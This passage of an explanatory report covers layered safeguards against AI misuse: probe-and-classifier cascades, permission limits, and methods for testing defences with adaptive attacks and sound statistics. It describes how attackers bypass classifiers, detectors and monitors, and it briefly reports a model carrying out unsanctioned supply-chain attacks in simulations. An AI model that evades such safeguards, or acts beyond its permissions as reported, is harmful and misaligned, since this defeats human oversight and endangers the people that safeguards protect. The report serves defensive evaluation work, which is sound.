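In the production system, a linear probe takes over the first stage. It scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reply. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are log-odds, as in the earlier section on probes. If the probe scores an exchange at 3 and the classifier scores it at −2, the result is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75, or a 68% probability of harm. If the classifier's score were −6, the result would be −1.05, or 26%. A very low classifier score can therefore outweigh a high probe score. This prevents some false positives, but it can also let through an attack that the probe flagged, if the attack lowers the classifier's score enough.

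Cunningham and colleagues had earlier tested weighted averages on recorded attacks. Combining a probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either alone. They chose the weights using the test data, which tends to make the result look better, but equal weights did almost as well.

For a month starting in December 2025, the researchers ran the production system in the background on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The researchers also had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, using eight harmful questions and the same standard for a serious vulnerability as before.

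| System | Compute, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. For classification, the production system needs 3.5% of the compute that the older system needs, and roughly a fortieth of what the single exchange classifier needs. Because the probe uses almost no compute, nearly all of what remains is spent on the 5.5% of traffic that the classifier checks.

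The evidence of better security is weaker. An attacker took 30 hours to find the one serious vulnerability, and nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. But with only one discovery, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, a range that includes the older system's 18.7. The systems also protected different models. The absence of a universal method is not conclusive either. Paid attackers found none for the earlier cascade, but experts outside that programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

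The drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% needs careful reading because it compares the new system with the figure originally published for its predecessor. In the researchers' own comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the production system.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their ten-token probe in a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the request.

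| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Request and reply | Request only |
| Main target | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Share escalated | 5.5% of real traffic | About 8% in one reported test setting |
| Can the probe block alone? | No | Yes, above τ₂ |
| Decision after escalation | Weighted average | The language model's verdict |

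When it consulted Flash about 8% of the time, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The error rate counts both misses and false positives and weights false positives most heavily, so it does not measure security alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can do better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its inference cost. That probably refers to a cascade that consults Flash less often, because sending it 8% of requests, if they were of average length, would cost about a twelfth as much as sending it all of them.

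The cascade has the same limit as any other. If an attacker gets the probe's score below τ₁, Flash never receives the request.

### Keeping checks and conversions together

The poster order suggests that software should convert the data once and give every later component the result. If the guard and the protected model share a tokeniser, the software can send both the same token IDs, and otherwise it can at least send them the same normalised text. Once a check has approved the data, no component should normalise, decode or shorten it without another check.

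Converting once means that a mistake in the conversion affects every safeguard. Operators can reduce this risk by also giving some filters the original characters. Like the extra copies described earlier, these should only provide more reasons to block.

The last check should cover the exact data that is about to take effect, which for a tool call is the function name and its final arguments. In the print shop, the tool check should compare 52 with the limit of 50, even if the order already has approval. An operator can log the same call so an investigator does not have to reconstruct it from the customer's message.

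The system also needs a rule for when a safeguard gives no answer. A guard may time out, crash or return text the software cannot convert into a label. If the system then allows the request, an attacker who can make the guard fail can get a request through without misleading it. Failing closed, which means blocking the request when a required check has not finished, prevents this.

Blocking every request on which a guard fails can cause many unnecessary refusals. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it adds about 1,000 refusals per million requests, twice as many as Anthropic's production system made in total. If the fault is brief, the software can retry or send the request to a backup guard. If the missing check concerns only tool use, the assistant can still answer with its tools turned off.

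### Limiting what a missed attack can do

A permission limit can reduce harm even when every detector misses the attack. Suppose the detectors miss 1% of attacks, and each missed attack lets someone spend £10,000 through a shopping assistant. The average loss is then £100 per attempted attack. If the payment software limits total spending to £50, the average falls to 50p. Detection alone would need a miss rate of 0.005% to achieve the same result. The limit has to apply to total spending, because an attacker could get around a limit on each payment by making many small ones.

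Several designs apply this principle to agents. CaMeL, described earlier, keeps untrusted documents from choosing which tools a program calls. Yang notes that CaMeL also checks permissions before each call. Of two related systems, FIDES tracks data from untrusted sources and applies fixed rules to its use, while Progent sets permissions for particular tools and arguments. For example, a Progent-style rule could let an assistant send e-mail only to addresses in the user's contacts.

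Maloyan proposes a similar control for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A permission table lists the tools each session may use, and a cryptographic signature lets the software detect altered calls. This adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. Together with other defences, such as running generated code in isolation, the control reduced average attack success from 53.7% to 12.4% across 847 test scenarios. That figure does not isolate the permission table's contribution.

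In 2023, Willison proposed a simpler design with two models. The privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted documents directly. The quarantined model has no tools, and it reads the documents and returns a structured summary. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with assumed detection rates. In their example, an instruction hidden in a document succeeds 80% of the time against the model alone, 76% with an input filter that mostly cannot inspect the document, and 42% with an output filter as well. Adding the quarantine reduces this to 4.2%.

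These success rates are calculated from the assumed detection rates, not measured, and the calculation treats the safeguards as independent. The quarantine may also fail if the summary can contain free text, because an injected instruction could then reach the privileged model. A field that accepts only a date or an amount leaves much less room for an instruction, but the value can still be false, so the software should check it against the limits of any action it will trigger.

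## How to test a layered defence

Replacing assumed success rates, such as the 4.2% in the quarantine example, with measured ones requires attacking the assembled system. Researchers rarely do this, and none of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues examined tested how mechanisms at different layers work together. The following plan builds up to such a test in four steps.

| Step | What a pass shows | What a pass does not show |
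|---|---|---|
| State the attacker's access, goal and budget | Other testers could repeat the test on the same terms | Real attackers will stay within those terms |
| Test each conversion with harmless text | In the cases tried, each safeguard checked the data that the next component used | Any safeguard can recognise an attack |
| Remove one safeguard at a time | The safeguard stops attacks that the others miss | It will still do so when attackers adapt |
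| Attack the whole system adaptively | These attackers failed with this access and budget | No successful attack exists |

### Stating the attacker's access

A test plan should define the attacker's abilities and what counts as success precisely enough for someone else to run the same test. For example, the attacker might have one paid account, be able to send text but not token IDs, know how every safeguard works, see only the final reply, and be limited to 50,000 queries in 30 days. The attack would succeed if one method gets detailed answers to at least six of eight harmful questions.

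Testers need to take particular care over what feedback the attacker gets, because the same system may withstand an attacker who gets one kind and fail against an attacker who gets another. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can query each safeguard separately, attackers who learn only which safeguard blocked a request, and attackers who see only the system's final answer.

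Test results can also depend on whether the testers know the defence's design. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice and compares its tool calls. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with it. Since designs often become public, a test by people who don't know the design can understate the risk.

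### Testing the conversions with harmless text

The operator can do this step without attacks by adding a temporary rule that makes every guard flag a nonsense phrase, such as "purple teapot protocol", and then sending the phrase by every route into the system. If a guard does not flag it, the phrase probably never reached that guard in a form it could check.

| Conversion | Harmless test | Correct result |
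|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Order "5² posters" | The filter, model and tool call all use the same quantity |
| Chat template | Paste a role marker into a message | The message produces no reserved tokens |
| Tokenisation | Submit "hugs" as "h, ug, s" | The service rejects or re-tokenises it |
| Long input | Put the phrase at the start, middle and end of a long document | The guard flags it in all three places |
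| Streaming | Have the model repeat the phrase across two batches of tokens | The guard flags it before the user receives all of it |
| Stored state | Change the adapter and resend the same text | The server computes new state |
| Guard failure | Switch off a required guard | The service blocks the request or turns off its tools |

Cunningham and colleagues found during development and testing that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks, even when the classifiers work. The operator should therefore run these tests on the deployed configuration and repeat them after every software update.

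### Removing one safeguard at a time

Using a fixed set of attacks, the tester can measure how much each safeguard adds:

contribution = successes without the safeguard − successes with all safeguards

If 20 of 1,000 attacks get past the full system and 50 get past it without the activation probe, the probe's contribution is 30.

Removing one safeguard at a time can hide the value of safeguards that overlap. Suppose two text guards catch the same 300 attacks, and nothing else catches them. Removing either guard changes nothing, but removing both lets 300 more attacks through. The tester should therefore also run each safeguard alone. With five safeguards, this means 12 configurations: five with one safeguard removed, five with one safeguard alone, the full system and the unprotected model. Testing every combination would take 2⁵ = 32.

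The tester should also run harmless requests through the same configurations to see which safeguards cause refusals. The attack results apply only to the attacks tested. Attackers who knew the probe had been removed would write different attacks, so the tester should repeat the adaptive attack without the most important safeguards.

### Why static test sets overstate protection

Suppose there are 1,000 known ways to phrase a forbidden request, and a defence blocks 990 of them. A test that tries each phrasing once reports an attack success rate of 1%. But an attacker who finds out which ten phrasings work can use them every time. The two kinds of test measure different things:

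static result = average success of the attacks in the set

adaptive result = success of the best attack found within the budget

Static attack sets also go out of date. They contain attacks that worked on earlier models, and developers may have trained the defence on those attacks or similar ones.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They chose and adapted an attack for each defence, and these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

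| Defence | Approach | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Added marks or repeated instructions in the prompt | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Training that changes harmful activations | 100% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |

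With a benchmark's static attacks, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% for the two prompt-based defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. In the earlier tests on Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers had kept the success rates of most attacks in single digits, and their developers had tried a wide range of attacks. Testing a defence against many attacks therefore does not replace testing it against an attack designed to defeat it.

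Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Automated testing can therefore miss attacks that people find. The human figure pools the work of hundreds of people, so a typical person may not do better than the software.

These results show that the defences can be broken, but not how hard that would be for a real attacker. The researchers deliberately allowed plenty of computing power, and their automated attack on the detectors received confidence scores that a service might hide. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. The paper reports that combining guardrails did not stop the attacks, but its main results come from testing each defence separately.

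Zhou and colleagues examined 20 defences against jailbreaks, prompt injection and similar attacks. The developers had done a full adaptive evaluation of five defences, a partial one of seven and none of the other eight. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence and reporting how many queries and how much computing power the attack used.

### Giving attackers less feedback

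On a set of clearly harmful requests, McKenzie and colleagues' strongest pipeline had an attack success rate of 0% against existing attacks and 71% against a staged attack designed for it. They had set its thresholds to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is far stricter than most services could be. Their design recommendations aim to give attackers less information and less chance to practise:

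- Make refusals look alike, whichever component caused them. For example, the protected model can write the refusal after a classifier flags a request.
- Run the remaining checks even after one has flagged a request, so that the response time does not reveal which check it was.
- Restrict direct access to the safeguards and to closely related models.
- Train safeguards on private data, or build them from a model that is not public.

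The extra checks should add little to the total computation if the system flags few requests. However, if replies take longer when a cascade's first stage escalates a request, the delay may still reveal the escalation, and hiding it would mean delaying other replies too. Uniform refusals also make it harder for legitimate users to work out what to rephrase, and keeping guards private prevents outsiders from finding faults as Kanwat did in Shieldstral. The operator's internal logs should still record which component flagged each request so that testers can tell which safeguards work.

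### Comparing 13 vulnerabilities with two

Even a large adaptive test may find too few vulnerabilities to compare two systems reliably. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's older system and two in 226,000 queries to its exchange classifier. The rate per query fell by about half, but chance could explain the difference.

A conditional binomial test takes the total of 15 vulnerabilities as given and asks how they would divide if the two systems were equally strong. Each vulnerability would then have a probability of appearing in the exchange classifier's test equal to that test's share of the queries:

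p = 226,000 / (695,000 + 226,000) ≈ 0.245

If X is the number that appear there, the probability of two or fewer is

P(X ≤ 2) = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³

≈ 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

If the systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. The exact 95% confidence interval for the exchange classifier's rate runs from about 5% to 210% of the older system's rate. The data are therefore consistent with the exchange classifier being either much less vulnerable than the older system or about twice as vulnerable.

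The second test was too short to be conclusive. With 226,000 queries, only a result of zero vulnerabilities would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the test had continued to 695,000 queries at the same rate of discovery, it would have found about six vulnerabilities, and the one-sided p-value would still have been 0.08.

All three of Anthropic's later systems use exchange classifiers, and together they had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Comparing their combined result with the older system's gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. This is somewhat better evidence for the newer designs as a group, but the choice to combine them came after the results were known, and the tests differed in other ways.

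### Dependent queries, rewards and discovery time

The calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent discoveries, but one person may send thousands of variations on an idea and report several related successes. If the 13 vulnerabilities came from five independent ideas and the other two came from one, the p-value would rise from 0.25 to 0.54. A better analysis would group the results by attacker and method.

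The query counts also depend on a filter. Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. A different classifier refuses different queries, so the filter may exclude different people in each test.

Anthropic changed the test for the two most recent systems. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for methods that worked on every question and less for narrower ones, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. The sample material probably made attacks easier to develop. But the lower rewards may have discouraged participants from reporting methods that worked on only six or seven questions, even though such methods still count as serious vulnerabilities. The paper describes no such changes between the two tests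 in the main comparison.

Discovery times are even weaker evidence. For methods that worked on all eight questions, the average of 27 hours comes from four discoveries and the average of 100 hours comes from one. The attackers reported these times themselves, and neither average includes people who gave up.

The researchers also point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours, but it had only one serious vulnerability. The shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time, even if the systems are equally strong. For example, if discovery times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 hours, the shortest of 13 averages less than five hours. Dividing everyone's hours by the number of discoveries avoids this problem and includes failed attempts. For the production system, this gives one serious vulnerability in about 1,736 hours.

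### Correcting for judge errors

Most tests use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Zhou and colleagues point out that the results depend on the judge's prompt and on models that change over time. Nasr and colleagues add that an attack can mislead the judge as well as the defence, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

A judge's mistakes matter most when few attacks succeed. If the judge recognises a share s of harmful replies and wrongly marks a share f of harmless ones as harmful, then

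observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge correctly flags 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. An observed attack success rate of 8% then corresponds to a true rate of about 3.5%. If no attack had succeeded, the observed rate would still have been about 5%.

To estimate s and f, people have to grade a sample of replies. The sample should come from the attack being tested, because a judge may make more mistakes on disguised replies than on ordinary ones. If the judge changes, the tester needs to regrade the old replies before comparing systems.

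Even with a perfect judge, a test must define what counts as a successful attack. McKenzie and colleagues count only replies with the highest harm score, whereas Anthropic's tests use the half-score standard described earlier.

### Thresholds set on one kind of traffic

A detection threshold that works on test data may be too strict or too lenient on real traffic. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 texts and chose each detector's threshold using data from the same sources. They then tested the detectors on three datasets from other sources without changing the thresholds.

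The table lists the detector with the highest macro-F1 on each set. Macro-F1 is an overall score that accounts for both missed attacks and harmless text wrongly flagged. The last two columns show how many attacks that detector and another one caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Test data | Best overall score | Attacks it caught | Attacks another detector caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa with structural rules | 96.0% | 94.5% (DeBERTa) |
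| New harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa | 52.2% | 58.8% (RoBERTa with rules) |
| Injections, and harmless text with suspicious words | Word frequencies | 54.5% | 60.0% (DeBERTa) |
| A larger set of standard injections | Sentence embeddings with rules | 23.6% | 30.5% (RoBERTa with rules) |

No detector was best throughout. On all three new sets, the detector with the best overall score caught fewer attacks at this false positive rate than another detector did. The results of a ready-made scanner based on the second version of Protect AI's filter varied just as much. It scored 0.72 overall on the standard injections but 0.45 on the set with harmless text that looks suspicious, where it caught only 0.3% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

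An operator should also expect worse results than the percentages in the table, because the researchers in effect used each test set's own scores to choose a threshold that gave exactly 5% false positives on that set. An operator has to choose the threshold before new traffic arrives.

Anthropic's results show a similar shift. Both systems in the main comparison refused 0.1% of public conversations, but on real traffic the older system refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The exchange classifier therefore refused about half as often in use, and a stricter threshold might have stopped more attacks. A fairer comparison would set both thresholds on the operator's own traffic.

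### Harmless refusals and weaker answers

Measuring a low refusal rate takes a large sample. If a system wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, a test with 10,000 of them will produce five refusals on average, but could easily produce anywhere from one to ten. With 200,000 requests, the average is 100, and the margin of error falls to about 20% of the rate.

The average refusal rate can also hide a problem for one group of users. Suppose a sample of 200,000 requests includes 1,000 chemistry questions, and the system wrongly refuses ten of them. That is 1% of the chemistry questions, but it adds only 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate. Testers therefore need separate samples for specialist subjects, languages, code and safe requests that resemble harmful ones.

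An attack may also weaken the model's answers, as in the science test described earlier, where two methods reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so a fairer measure is

ability kept = (accuracy under attack − 25%) / (normal accuracy − 25%)

By this measure, one method left the model with about 15% of its ability and the other left it with about 49%. Testers should report this figure beside the attack success rate, and measure it with questions as difficult as the task they are worried about. A large loss of ability makes a particular attack less useful, but it is weak evidence about the next attack.

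### Tests on production services

Zhou and colleagues found that 45 of 70 attack and measurement studies (64.3%) included a production service, compared with 15 of 50 defence studies (30.0%). Access probably explains part of the gap, since anyone with an account can attack a service but only the provider can change its model or serving software. Most published results for defences come from models that the researchers controlled.

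A provider can run a new safeguard in the background on real traffic without affecting users, as Anthropic did with its production system. This measures how often the safeguard would refuse requests. But it does not show how attackers would respond, because the safeguard does not yet block anything.

Outside testers can help to fill this gap. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, draws on tests the institute has run since November 2023. According to the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute could bypass every system it tested, although protection varied between companies. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

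In *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Davies (2025) reports that bypassing safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. These headline figures leave out which filters, classifiers or monitors were active, so readers cannot tell from them which safeguard made the difference.

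AISI describes what it tested in more detail in its other work. In biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, it attacked the safeguards end to end and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against what it calls the best defended systems. In July, it published early lessons from testing the monitors that AI companies use internally. In another case study, AISI warns that the way testers select attacks can make a monitor look more reliable than it is.

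In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI's summary does not list which safeguards were active. The result concerns the model's own behaviour, so it does not measure how well classifiers or other safeguards would stop such attacks.

AISI also publishes guidance for developers who run their own tests. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (February 2025) sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan, with a template of questions to answer. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) gives an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

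A newer AISI tool, optstop, helps testers decide how long to run a test. It is designed to continue where results are uncertain and stop where estimates are precise or stable. This suits refusal rates and static attack sets, but is riskier for adaptive attacks, because an attacker may fail for many hours before finding a method that works every time.
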